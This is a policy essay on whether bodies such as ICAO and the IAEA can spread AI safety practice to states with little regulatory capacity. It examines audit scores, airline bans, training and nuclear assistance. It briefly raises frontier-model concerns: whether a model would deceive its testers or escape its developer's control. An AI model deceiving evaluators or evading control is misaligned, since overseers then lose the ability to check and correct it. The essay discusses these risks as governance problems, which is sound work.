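# Technical intergovernmental bodies as channels for spreading AI safety practice to low-capacity states

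## How international bodies influence states with little regulatory capacity

Governments without their own regulators and engineers have long relied on international organisations. Aviation, nuclear energy, policing and telecommunications each have an intergovernmental organisation that writes guidance, trains officials and in some cases inspects what governments do afterwards. All four organisations have begun to work on artificial intelligence, as have newer summits, institutes and United Nations processes that deal with AI in general. It is not obvious whether the four organisations or the newer bodies do more for the states with the fewest regulators. Their help can also do damage, because a respected organisation's name can make a bad system look sound.

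Suppose an interior ministry in a small state employs four people with technical training, who spend most of their time maintaining the email system. A foreign vendor offers the ministry a face-recognition system for the capital's bus stations, free for the first year. To test it, the ministry would need photographs that resemble its own population, a way to count false matches, someone with the authority to decide how many false matches are acceptable, and a contract that lets it read the system's logs. It has none of these, so unless it refuses the offer, it must either trust the vendor or get outside help.

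A low-capacity state is one whose regulators lack the staff, money, laws or technical skill to supervise a technology. The label fits a sector better than a country, since one government may run a competent air-safety office but have nobody who can examine an algorithm. Rich states have gaps too. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of why states fall short of their treaties, points out that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and the ability to control such exports were presumably at their highest.

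There is little data on AI governance in low-capacity states. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), but only three of the countries are lower-middle- or low-income.

A technical intergovernmental body is an organisation of states with a mandate for one sector. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for example, is the UN agency that sets standards for international aviation and audits how well governments supervise it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps states use nuclear technology and inspects them to check that none of it goes into weapons. INTERPOL connects the police forces of its member countries and runs databases for them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that allocates radio frequencies and agrees technical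 standards for networks.

A general AI forum, by contrast, deals with AI across all sectors. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists more than a dozen such intergovernmental efforts, including those of the G7 and BRICS. The paper argues for a system centred on the UN, so emphasising how scattered these efforts are helps its case. The list includes an AI summit that the ITU convenes, so one organisation can be both a technical body and a general AI forum.

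### Two meanings of AI safety

AI safety practice is what an organisation does to keep AI from causing harm: testing before use, human oversight, security, incident reporting, and refusing or ending unsafe uses. It covers two different jobs. One is the safe use of AI within a sector, such as software that advises reactor operators or AI cameras at a bus station. The other is the safety of frontier models themselves, such as whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or whether its developer can keep it under control.

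*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on why checks on AI lag behind its use in poorer countries, examines the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government institutes that study advanced models. According to the paper, none of these institutes has a mandate to monitor systems already in use or to measure their effects on the people those systems score and serve. That is a sweeping claim, and in richer countries ordinary regulators do some of this work. The interior ministry has no such regulator, so the description is fair in its case.

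Sector bodies have the opposite gap, because experience inspecting airlines gives little insight into whether a general-purpose model will deceive its testers. Which channel is better therefore depends on which meaning of safety is at issue. A sector body could do well on police cameras but have nothing to offer on frontier models. A police force that uses a general-purpose model as an assistant faces both problems at once.

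*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, lists eight functions that international institutions could serve for frontier AI. Four concern science and access: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. The paper combines these functions into four model institutions: a scientific commission, a governance organisation, a collaborative that widens access to AI, and a joint safety research project. It leaves open whether any of the four should be new or grow out of an existing organisation.

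Implementation support and compliance monitoring matter most to a state that cannot test the AI systems it buys. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found early efforts to set norms for AI but little support for implementation, oversight or certification. They cite ICAO, the ITU and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, as precedents for this missing work.

*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity capacity in poorer countries, reports an argument from the policy literature that the most productive way to close the AI capacity gap is to strengthen institutions that already govern neighbouring fields. It also cites a division of that gap into infrastructure, technical talent, real participation in global negotiations, and the institutional ability to enforce international norms at home. Sector bodies look well placed to help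 with talent and enforcement, while a general forum can more naturally offer a seat in negotiations.

### From rule to consequence

An international body might want the ministry to have a trained person compare the two pictures before any officer acts on a face match. Several things have to happen before that changes what officers do at the bus station.

The wording of an international body's rules or guidance matters a good deal. A call for "meaningful human oversight" is too vague for a regulator with four technicians to act on. But Chayes and Chayes observe that detailed treaty rules generate loopholes and can grow so complicated that only a small circle of experts understands them. A low-capacity state is unlikely to have such experts.

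Training comes next, followed by national law, where many international rules are held up. Chayes and Chayes take the example of a treaty under which states promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent. Power stations and drivers produce the gas, so each government that signs must pass a decree, write detailed regulations and enforce them against private parties. By contrast, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere bans something only states do, and any state, however poor, can refrain from it.

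The comparison applies to AI. Checking every facial recognition match takes staff, money and supervision every day, as cutting emissions does. Refusing facial recognition cameras is more like not testing a bomb, and may be the one AI safety practice within every government's reach, provided someone there knows enough to see a reason for it.

Ho and colleagues describe a range of ways to monitor states' compliance, from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections by the IAEA. ICAO's approach falls between the two. Its auditors examine a state's oversight of aviation and calculate an effective implementation score, the percentage of applicable audit questions with a satisfactory result. The World Internet Conference presents the IAEA as a model for AI because the agency combines inspection with technical assistance. This combination means the same visiting staff can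 find a problem and help fix it.

Finally, failure can have severe consequences in aviation, because other governments may keep a state's airlines out of their airspace. Ho and colleagues suggest an AI equivalent, in which countries refuse to import AI from states that an international organisation has not certified. That would put pressure on countries that export AI, but the interior ministry exports none, so the ban would not affect it. They also suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part. This would affect the ministry, although a vendor outside the scheme could still sell it the cameras.

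States do not always need outside pressure to adopt international standards. Ho and colleagues note that many states adopt FATF's standards without being full members because they think it is in their own interest. Still, most of what the AI summits have produced so far is voluntary, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, so on paper at least these efforts stop near the start of the sequence.

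### Why governments adopt a practice

Most outside help to low-capacity states is capacity building, which is training, advice, equipment or money intended to let a government do a task itself. Whether training works depends on why governments adopt practices, and scholars have given at least three explanations for that. The evidence for them comes from science ministries, environmental treaties, schools, budgets and courts, not from AI, and all of it predates modern AI systems.

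Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, asked why so many states set up government offices for science policy within a few decades. Adoption did not correlate with how many scientists a state had or how strong its military reasons were for funding them, as it would have if need were the cause. The Congo created its national research council in 1963, when it reported nine scientists in research jobs, and Cameroon created one in 1965, when it reported eighty.

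Finnemore argues that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, taught governments that a proper state coordinates its science. UNESCO ran or began missions to set up science coordination offices in fifteen countries, including Ethiopia, Iran and Zambia. In Lebanon, UNESCO official Yvan de Hemptinne drafted a law for a national science council that guaranteed it at least 1 percent of the state budget, and UNESCO combined his draft with one by a Lebanese commission. Even where governments wrote their own laws, nearly all the documents cited UNESCO's regional conferences as having prompted them.

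Finnemore worked from UNESCO's archives in Paris and concedes that this may bias her account towards UNESCO, but the Congolese case is hard to explain without UNESCO's influence. The Congolese council had only nine scientists to coordinate, so it can't have had much to do. The study shows that an international body's teaching can lead states to create offices, but not what those offices achieved.

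Chayes and Chayes assume that governments generally mean to keep their promises, and they trace many failures to vague treaty language, the time that social and economic change takes, and a lack of money and expertise. Their best evidence for this last cause is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. By 1991, only about half the members had fully met the requirement to report their yearly consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the states with missing reports were developing countries, most of which could not comply without technical help. On this account, the right response is usually training and money rather than punishment.

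How far that applies to AI depends on what the ministry wants. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that a general willingness to comply is an assumption nobody can verify, and that some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of carrying them out. Reporting on chemicals requires some paperwork, but limits on face recognition would take away a tool that a government's police may badly want. Sector guidance on AI in policing is therefore more like a human rights treaty than like the ozone reports, and a lack of means may not be why a government fails to comply.

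The least hopeful account is that governments copy the outward forms of capable states without performing their functions. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this isomorphic mimicry. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission delivered a modern courthouse costing millions of dollars. Judges used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique adopted model budget laws and an advanced payments system. On a standard international assessment, it averaged a B on indicators of changes in form and a C on indicators of what officials did in practice. Ministry officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

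Pritchett and colleagues also estimate that the fifteen weakest states would need 672 years on average to reach Singapore's present capability. That figure assumes each country keeps improving at its average rate since independence, and it relies on indices built largely from expert judgement, so it isn't very reliable. The cases are more persuasive, though there are only three, and the writers knew them well and chose them themselves. The argument has lasted all the same, and Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) returned to it in "Looking Like a State", a chapter of their book *Building State Capability*.

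They are critical of training. When a policy fails, it is nearly always true that the staff lacked skills, so training is the natural response. Donors also like it, partly because sessions are easy to count. But better-trained staff will not rescue an organisation that is attempting far more than it can manage. India's national schools programme of 2001 paid for teacher training along with much else. Researchers had found 48 percent of teachers absent in the rural areas they surveyed in 1996, and their preliminary figure when they returned in 2008 was the same.

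Pritchett and colleagues doubt that copying practices from elsewhere works for tasks that require many discretionary, face-to-face decisions, but they exempt problems that have one technical answer everywhere, such as a vaccine. A technical standard for network equipment is closer to the vaccine, while an officer's decision whether to stop a man because a camera picked him out plainly belongs with the discretionary tasks.

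Suppose an international body trains two hundred of a ministry's officers to review face matches. If Finnemore's account holds, a review unit and a written policy should appear soon afterwards, perhaps even in a country with hardly any cameras. If Chayes and Chayes are right, officers should also start rejecting false matches, provided the ministry wanted that and the money lasts. Pritchett and colleagues would expect the unit and the policy to appear while matches go unchecked as before. Because all three accounts predict new policies, counting policies cannot distinguish them, but records of what officers did with the matches could. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), which unlike these accounts concerns AI, recommends going beyond traditional training programmes to research centres at local universities, fellowships and local think tanks. That is sensible if skills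 are the shortage, but it would help less where the police prefer to use the cameras without the checks.

### Six questions for every organisation

ICAO and an AI summit differ so much that comparing them needs the same questions each time.

1. Whom does it reach? A body may have nearly every state as a member and still train mainly the officials of governments that could have managed without it.

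2. How specific is it? Guidance is of most use to a ministry with four technicians when it sets out who should check what, and when.

3. Does anyone check? Self-reporting left the Montreal Protocol with full reports from only about half its members, and that was a duty few had reason to evade.

4. What does failure cost? The answer may be a closed airspace, lost access to a shared system, embarrassment or nothing at all. For AI it also matters whether the cost falls on the government that uses a system or only on countries that sell one.

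5. What measurably changed? Sessions held and strategies published are evidence of form. Fewer accidents or false arrests would be evidence of function, as would a system that a government tested and then turned down. Such evidence is scarcer, and some of it comes from fields other than AI, where it can only suggest what to expect.

6. What harm may it have helped? Assistance can bring legitimation, which means making a system or policy look acceptable because a respected body has supported it. The UN gives states goTravel, software for screening airline passengers, and a government that misuses software of that kind can point to where it came from. The risk is greatest where the organisation hands over a working tool and nobody goes back to see how the government uses it.

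## Aviation: ICAO's safety audits and its first work on AI

ICAO has audited governments' supervision of aviation safety since 1999, and it publishes enough figures for outsiders to test its claims of success. That record makes aviation the strongest case that a sector body can raise a weak state's capacity. But almost all of the record concerns pilots, aircraft and airports. ICAO's organised work on AI dates mostly from 2025 and does not seem to have produced a rule that auditors could check compliance with.

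### How an audit works

ICAO's auditors examine governments, and they look at airlines mainly to see whether the government is supervising them. A rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s prompted the audit programme, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024. ICAO audits rich and poor states alike. In 2024 its auditors spent two weeks each in China and the United States, and a little less in Benin and Zambia.

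ICAO divides a government's supervision of aviation into eight critical elements. Five are things a regulator needs: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with staff and money, qualified personnel, and technical guidance and tools. The other three are its duties to license or certify people and companies before they operate, inspect them afterwards, and make them fix what the inspectors find.

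To measure all this, auditors work through a list of protocol questions. The 2020 edition, which they used throughout 2022 to 2024, has 790. Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. One topic, for example, is whether the state keeps track of the faults its inspectors find at airlines. Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, with no half marks, and then calculate the effective implementation score:

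Score (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose a small state has no aircraft industry, so 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to it. If the auditors are satisfied on 420 of the remaining 700, the state scores 60 percent. If it then writes 35 procedures that the auditors found missing, and ICAO accepts them, its score rises to 455 out of 700, or 65 percent, though it may not have inspected any more aircraft.

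That calculation gives every question equal weight, whether it concerns the format of an accident report or the inspection of an airline's fleet. ICAO has tried to correct for this with two further scores, one covering only the three elements of daily work and the other only the "priority" questions that bear most directly on operational safety.

When auditors mark a question not satisfactory, ICAO issues a finding. The state has to prove that it complies, since ICAO issues a finding whenever it cannot obtain enough evidence. The state then draws up a plan to correct the fault, and the finding stays open until ICAO has checked the result. ICAO can send a validation mission, in which a team of experts collects evidence in the country. It can also check from headquarters, but only for questions that need no visit. Most of those concern laws, regulations, policies and procedures, so changes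 on paper are the easiest for a state to get credit for.

A significant safety concern is much more serious than an ordinary finding. ICAO raises one when a state creates an immediate risk to international flights by letting someone keep using a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements. For example, a state might let an airline keep its operating certificate although nobody had ever checked its maintenance. These concerns are rare. According to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*, ICAO raised one new safety concern in 2025, and eight under a separate audit programme for aviation security, which deals with threats such as bombs and hijacking.

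The programme is small for its task. ICAO had a roster of 114 auditors at the end of 2024, many of them on loan from national governments. States asked to postpone ten visits from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 ICAO completed 15 safety audits and six validation missions. At that pace it would need about 13 years to audit all 193 member states once. It instead chooses which states to visit by risk, based on past results, air traffic volume and progress on old findings.

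### What the scores show

The average score rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024. That average covers the 159 states that had received at least one visit under the programme's present form, and the missing states include some of the weakest. The programme, though called universal, still has trouble reaching very small states and states at war. ICAO has never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen, and it has examined Afghanistan and Iraq only through documents.

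The averages for each critical element are more informative than the total. The table gives them for the world and for ICAO's West and Central African region, which had some of the lowest scores in 2014.

| Critical element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2014 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 82.6 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
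| Authority with staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 | 44.3 | 71.2 |
| Qualified personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 | 34.5 | 61.0 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | 45.3 | 65.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | 39.5 | 58.4 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 34.5 | 48.5 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | 28.5 | 35.7 |

Worldwide, the five elements that equip a regulator gained 9.6 points on average, and the three that cover its daily work gained less than four. In West and Central Africa, the score for aviation law has risen by almost 15 points since 2014 and now exceeds the world average. The score for resolving safety issues, which measures whether regulators make airlines and airports fix known problems, rose by about seven points, from 28.5 to 35.7 percent, so the region's regulators still fail most of the questions in that area.

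This looks like form without function. According to ICAO, inspectors of air navigation services often work from guidance that their authority wrote to mirror the audit questions, when they need checklists of what to verify and how. An inspector can show an auditor such a manual and may still not know what to look for in a control tower.

Some of West and Central Africa's gains were in practice, not only on paper. The region's score for licensing and certification rose by 19 points and its score for surveillance by 14, both far more than the world average. ICAO's auditors can see inspection records and interview inspectors, so a state can't easily raise these scores just by passing a decree. The region started so low that it is still well behind.

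Staffing seems to be the main obstacle. ICAO reports that 45 percent of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because industry pays more. About 40 percent have no working procedure for escalating penalties when an airline fails to correct its faults, and more than half lack a database of accidents and incidents good enough to analyse. A government that wants to supervise AI will compete for engineers who can earn even more elsewhere, and it will start without the decades of practice and detailed international rulebook that states have in aviation.

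The results of repeat audits are less encouraging than the ten-year average. ICAO compared the latest audit score with the previous one for every state that had been audited more than once. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34, for an average net gain of 4.94 points. ICAO's conclusion that states tend to improve with each new audit is generous, given that 44 percent of them scored lower.

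In 47 of the 89 cases the score changed by 15 points or more, and 21 of those changes were decreases. Some of these changes must be real, since a small authority can lose most of its competence when three inspectors resign for airline jobs. But different auditors may also judge the same office differently, and scores that vary this much are a poor basis for ranking countries whose results are a few points apart.

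### Did the audits cause the improvement?

ICAO suggests that its safety audits, which began in 1999, account for at least some of the fall in fatal accidents. Its main evidence is a chart covering 1975 to 2024. The chart plots the actual number of fatal accidents, which trends downwards, alongside the number there would have been, given actual traffic, if the accident rate had stayed at the lowest level it reached between 1975 and 1999. ICAO implies that the gap between the two lines is the effect of the audits.

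The chart can't show that the audits caused the fall in accidents. The accident rate per flight had been falling for decades before the audits, as engines, navigation and pilot training improved, and there is no reason to think the decline would have stopped in 1999 without them. ICAO itself credits technology, growing concern about safety and other oversight measures along with the audits. A better test would compare audited states with similar unaudited ones, but ICAO has audited 187 states and the rest are mostly tiny or at war, so hardly any comparison group exists.

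The rise in scores is better evidence, because the audits aim directly at what the scores measure. It has problems as well:

- **Choice of states.** ICAO picks states partly because their earlier results were poor. If a score was unusually low through bad luck or a harsh audit team, the next one will probably be higher whatever the state does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it would produce improvement even if audits had no effect at all.

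- **Timing.** States can ask for a visit, and ICAO considers how much documented progress they have made before it agrees. A state that has just fixed its problems has every reason to ask, while one that expects a bad result can try to postpone. ICAO may now answer a postponement with a formal demand for information and eventually with a significant safety concern.

- **Validation missions.** These go back to questions that the state failed, so they will usually push a score up. Only a new audit is likely to show that something else has decayed in the meantime. The 2024 average therefore contains gains that nobody has yet tested with a full audit.

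- **Changing questions.** ICAO recalculates scores whenever it revises the questions, so the 2014 and 2024 figures may not measure quite the same thing. The direction of the error is unclear, and the problem will return, because a new edition applies to visits that start after 1 July 2025.

ICAO began auditing pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness in 1999, and added accident investigation, air navigation services and airports in 2005. In 2024 the three older subjects all had average scores above 71 percent, and the three newer ones were all below 67 percent. This is weak evidence that audits raise scores over time, because the gap could also exist if governments simply care more about pilots and aircraft than about accident investigators.

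There is little independent research on the question. Researchers have used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for estimating relationships among measured and underlying factors, to link ICAO's scores with two of the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, government effectiveness and regulatory quality. They found that states with more effective governments also supervise aviation better, and that this link was clearer than the one with regulatory quality.

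This finding supports the score as a measure, since an audit that gave high marks to otherwise incapable governments would be suspect. But a high score may mostly reflect a civil service that was already competent before the audit. The association does not show which of the two causes the other, or whether something else, such as national income, causes both.

General government competence can't fully explain the scores, however, because one would then expect the eight elements to move more or less together. Worldwide, the score for qualified personnel rose by 14.7 points, while the score for resolving safety issues rose by two. The big gains are in things that an outside body can teach or draft, which is roughly what one would expect if audits and assistance had an effect that stopped short of enforcement. This reading would be wrong if states had other reasons to train inspectors in exactly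 those years, and some of them probably did.

ICAO also combines the audits with assistance, which makes it even harder to separate their effects. In 2014, the first year of the ten-year comparison, it started its No Country Left Behind initiative to help states put its standards into practice. ICAO reports that in 2025 it ran 109 assistance projects with 137 states and 12 international organisations, trained more than 30,000 people and awarded 979 fellowships. These figures don't show whether the assistance worked. Some of the money comes from industry. At ICAO's 2026 assistance symposium, Airbus and Boeing both promised contributions to safety training and similar work, according to ATC News' *GISS 2026 concludes with global commitments to strengthen aviation implementation and capacity* (2026).

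### Ratings and airline bans

ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or fine a government. Its audits have force largely because other governments act on the same standards, and two of those governments have systems for doing so.

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated countries on whether their aviation regulators meet ICAO's standards, placing those that do in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and the European Commission can ban every airline certified by a regulator it distrusts.

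Thailand felt this pressure in 2015. ICAO's auditors found that its regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them, and ICAO raised a significant safety concern. Japan and South Korea restricted new Thai flights, and in December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. By then the Thai government had replaced the responsible department with a new civil aviation authority, which later re-examined the country's international airlines. ICAO lifted its concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025. Thailand had the money to act fast and strong reasons to do so, because it depends heavily on tourists who arrive by air.

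Nepal fared worse, because the EU banned all its airlines in December 2013 and kept the ban after ICAO lifted its own safety concern in 2017. Foreign governments evidently treat ICAO's findings as one piece of evidence and decide for themselves. That protects their passengers, but it also means that a poor state can satisfy ICAO and still have its airlines shut out of foreign markets.

The pressure is also uneven because the FAA rates only countries whose airlines fly to the United States or share flight numbers with American carriers, and a European ban has little effect on a state whose airlines never flew to Europe. People who take domestic flights in a country with a weak regulator get no protection from either system unless the government improves its supervision of all flights to win back the foreign routes.

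### Sharing inspectors

Some states will never have enough aircraft to justify a full team of specialists. ICAO advises them to consider delegating part of the work to another state or to a regional safety oversight organisation, which employs inspectors on behalf of several governments. Grenada, Saint Lucia and three other small island states belong to one such organisation, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. ICAO sent validation missions to all five states on the same dates in 2022 and again in 2023.

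A regional body lets five islands share one airworthiness engineer, who then gets enough work to stay in practice. It may also find it easier to pay a decent salary and to stand up to a national airline with personal ties to the minister.

Delegation does not remove a government's legal responsibility, however, and ICAO insists that each state keep enough staff to deal with the regional body and understand its reports. For accident investigation, it suggests that a state that delegates everything could manage with a permanent staff of one to three. The interior ministry with four technical employees could not test a face-recognition system alone, but it could probably spare one person to question a regional laboratory that tested systems for ten countries. ICAO's work includes no such arrangement for AI, and the ten countries would still have to agree on who pays.

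### What ICAO has done about AI

ICAO's most concrete step on AI so far is in aviation security. Airports have begun to use AI to look for weapons and other prohibited items in X-ray images of bags. In April 2025 the Aviation Security Panel, a group of experts that advises ICAO, set up a task force on AI. The panel's Emirati member proposed it, with co-sponsors from countries including Brazil, Nigeria and Germany. According to the United Arab Emirates' *Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Aviation Security (AVSEC)* (2025), the task force is to define how AI relates to security, find areas where it can help, and write a strategy and roadmap for its use.

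The task force was due to report to the panel's next meeting, but ICAO does not appear to have published any findings from it since. In June 2025, ICAO's Cybersecurity Panel discussed whether AI creates new kinds of attack or only makes familiar ones easier, and agreed to study the question and coordinate with the task force.

ICAO's member states received several papers on AI at their Assembly in autumn 2025. China described its progress with automated X-ray screening. South Korea, with China's support, asked for international guidance on certifying the performance of such systems. According to ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 13* (2025), the committee welcomed the task force, noted a growing need for methods of evaluating AI, and called for caution and a thorough understanding of the technology's risks. It also recognised that certification is each state's responsibility.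 Passenger Terminal Today, a trade publication, reports that the Assembly endorsed both the task force and ICAO's new policy on innovation.

That sentence about responsibility matters a great deal to a low-capacity state. To certify an AI scanner, someone has to run bags with hidden weapons through it, count how many it misses and how often it raises a false alarm, and decide what error rates are acceptable. When the vendor updates the software, those results may no longer hold. Small states often avoid this testing by buying equipment that American or European laboratories have already tested. The committee encouraged states to share information and collaborate on testing, which would help, but it did not create a shared laboratory or require anyone to publish results.

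ICAO has meanwhile been much quicker to promote AI. In November 2024 it supported a conference in Türkiye called "AI in the Sky", where its Secretary General, Juan Carlos Salazar, gave a speech describing AI and big data as "fundamental enablers of our strategic vision" (Salazar, 2024). ICAO's press release, *Global aviation leaders chart path for artificial intelligence integration at Antalya conference*, presents AI as already revolutionising safety and efficiency. ICAO also put modernisation through AI on the programme of its October 2026 Security Week in Kazakhstan (ATC News, *A New Era of Aviation Security Requires Global Action*) and offered companies sponsorship and exhibition packages for the event (ATC News, *Take Your Place at ICAO Security Week 2026*, 2026). An ICAO symposium on AI in aviation is also listed for 2027.

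Good screening software may well find more bombs than a tired human does, and an aviation body that ignored AI would be failing at its job. But an official from a small aviation authority who attended these events, where vendors would also be present, would hear many reasons to buy AI and few instructions on how to check it.

ICAO's safety requirements for AI are much less developed. ICAO reports that in 2025 its Assembly endorsed a new edition of the Global Air Navigation Plan, which now incorporates the United Nations' principles on the use of AI. These principles are much less specific than the protocol questions in a safety audit, which an auditor can mark satisfactory or not. AI is not one of the audit's eight subject areas, and the separate area added in the newest edition of the questions covers national safety programmes.

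The audits may still cover AI indirectly. States must already make sure that airlines and airports identify and manage their own risks, including those from a new AI tool in a maintenance hangar. An able inspector could ask about the tool under the existing rules, but this seems very unlikely in states where the audits find too few inspectors to carry out ordinary surveillance.

### Certifying governments for AI

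*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a system for AI modelled on those of ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the FATF. It develops the import ban that Ho and colleagues mention. A new International AI Organization would certify states whose regulation met international standards, rather than certifying companies or individual AI systems. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold inputs such as specialised chips from those states.

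An ICAO-style system for AI is attractive because a small international staff could check whether national regulators are able to inspect AI systems, instead of inspecting every system itself. ICAO's auditors already do this for national regulators of airlines. Large markets would impose the penalty. China and the United States both accepted ICAO audits in 2024, so great powers will sometimes let international inspectors examine their regulators. But aviation safety audits reveal few military or commercial secrets, and neither country risked serious consequences from its audit. An audit of how they supervise their leading AI companies would be far more sensitive.

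Standards are a bigger difficulty, because nobody has a list for AI comparable to ICAO's 790 audit questions. Those questions rest on eighty years of agreement on things like runway lengths and pilot licences, and most of them change slowly. AI experts still disagree on how to tell whether a powerful model is safe. ICAO used its 2020 questions until the middle of 2025, and at the present rate it would take over a decade to audit every country. An AI regulator audited on that schedule could be supervising technology that did not exist at its last audit.

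Border enforcement would also be harder for AI. An aircraft displays its registration, so an airport can tell which government is responsible for it. Nothing about a car part or an insurance service shows whether the company behind it used an AI model from an uncertified country, and the company may not know either.

The main objection for low-capacity states is that many would fail an AI audit for lack of staff, however willing they were, if almost half the world's governments struggle to keep enough aviation inspectors. Losing access to chips would hurt these states, but the import ban, like Ho and colleagues' version, would not affect a ministry that only buys AI. A scheme for these states would need to assess whether the buyer can test and refuse a system, and fund the staff who do the testing.

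## Nuclear energy: IAEA assistance, its side effects and its guidance on AI

Since governments founded the IAEA in 1957, its two jobs, spreading nuclear technology and keeping it out of weapons, have been in tension. It has trained scientists from most of the world's poorer states and sent equipment to those states. Few organisations have spent longer helping weak governments with a technology that can do enormous harm. Political scientists have studied whether this help made the harm more likely. Nobody can yet answer that question for AI. The IAEA's guidance on AI is recent and deals mainly with nuclear power plants, which most low-capacity states do not have.

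### A promise in exchange for help

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology in 1953 under the slogan "Atoms for Peace", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this sharing part of a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology, and the IAEA helps them use it.

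IAEA members disagree about what its aid is for. *Who Gets What from IOs?*, Getmansky's study of which countries received the aid between 2004 and 2012, reports that developing countries see it as development assistance. The richer countries that pay for most of it see it as a concession they make so that the IAEA can concentrate on inspections and safety. The United States paid a quarter of the aid fund in those years.

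The link between aid and inspections is informal. A state can sign an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities as well as check declared ones. No state has to sign one to receive aid, but according to Getmansky the IAEA and its richer members use aid to encourage signatures. In 2006 the IAEA refused Iran's request for safety assistance with a research reactor because it feared a weapons programme. The refusal also denied the operators advice that could have made the reactor safer. Iran agreed to apply the protocol as part of its 2015 nuclear deal, and then asked for the aid to resume.

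IAEA inspectors look for missing nuclear material. They measure uranium and plutonium and compare the results with a plant's records, and a state with an inspection agreement has to admit them. It isn't their job to judge whether the plant's operators are competent. Safety is each government's own responsibility, and the IAEA deals with it mostly through guidance and visits that states request. A ministry that wanted to know whether its AI system worked would need something like this safety work, which has little power to compel states, though people who call for "an IAEA for AI" often have the inspectors in mind.

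### Help on request

The IAEA gives aid mainly through technical cooperation projects, in which it pays for training, expert advice or equipment. Few of these projects involve power reactors. A project might train hospital staff to use radioactive materials in diagnosis, or help a water authority trace groundwater with isotopes. In 2012 the IAEA spent $45.4 million (in 2009 dollars) on national projects in 119 countries, or about $380,000 per country. That would buy some equipment and a few fellowships but not pay a regulator's staff for long.

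Governments must apply for IAEA assistance with a proposal that includes a work plan and timetable and explains how the project fits a national programme and why nuclear technology is the best way to reach its goal. If the project involves nuclear material, the IAEA also assesses whether the country can handle it safely. IAEA staff comment on the proposal and the government revises it, and after several rounds the Board of Governors, the agency's main decision-making body, approves the funding. A health ministry with one physicist may struggle to complete this process. The IAEA also says it aims to fill identified gaps, which assumes that the country already has some capacity.

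The IAEA also publishes safety standards, which set out principles, requirements and recommendations for protecting people from radiation. Most states are free to ignore them, but those that want technical cooperation are expected to sign an agreement with terms on safety standards, physical protection and peaceful use. The agreement makes some of the voluntary guidance binding, at least for the project receiving aid.

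The IAEA's Milestones Approach guides governments that are considering a first nuclear power plant. It divides the preparation, which usually takes more than a decade, into three phases and lists 19 issues to work on in each, including the law, the regulator, the electricity grid, waste and funding. After the first phase, the government should know enough to decide whether it wants a reactor. It should be ready to invite bids after the second and to start the plant after the third. According to *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), the IAEA's report to its members for July 2024 to June 2025, the agency was also finishing a safety roadmap with priorities, steps and staffing needs for a first reactor.

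The sequence is useful because the government learns what it must be able to do before it buys anything. The interior ministry that accepts a free year of face recognition takes the system first and learns this afterwards. Under a similar sequence for AI, the ministry would name the person who decides on acceptable error rates, and only then sign a contract.

Much of the IAEA's other help concerns laws and regulators. In the same twelve months it commented on the nuclear laws or draft laws of 13 states and taught 64 people from 59 states at its Nuclear Law Institute. It also ran a course for new radiation regulators in Accra from May to July 2024, far longer than the usual workshop. But the IAEA mostly reports the events it held and who attended, so, as with ICAO's fellowship figures, it's hard to tell whether regulation has improved.

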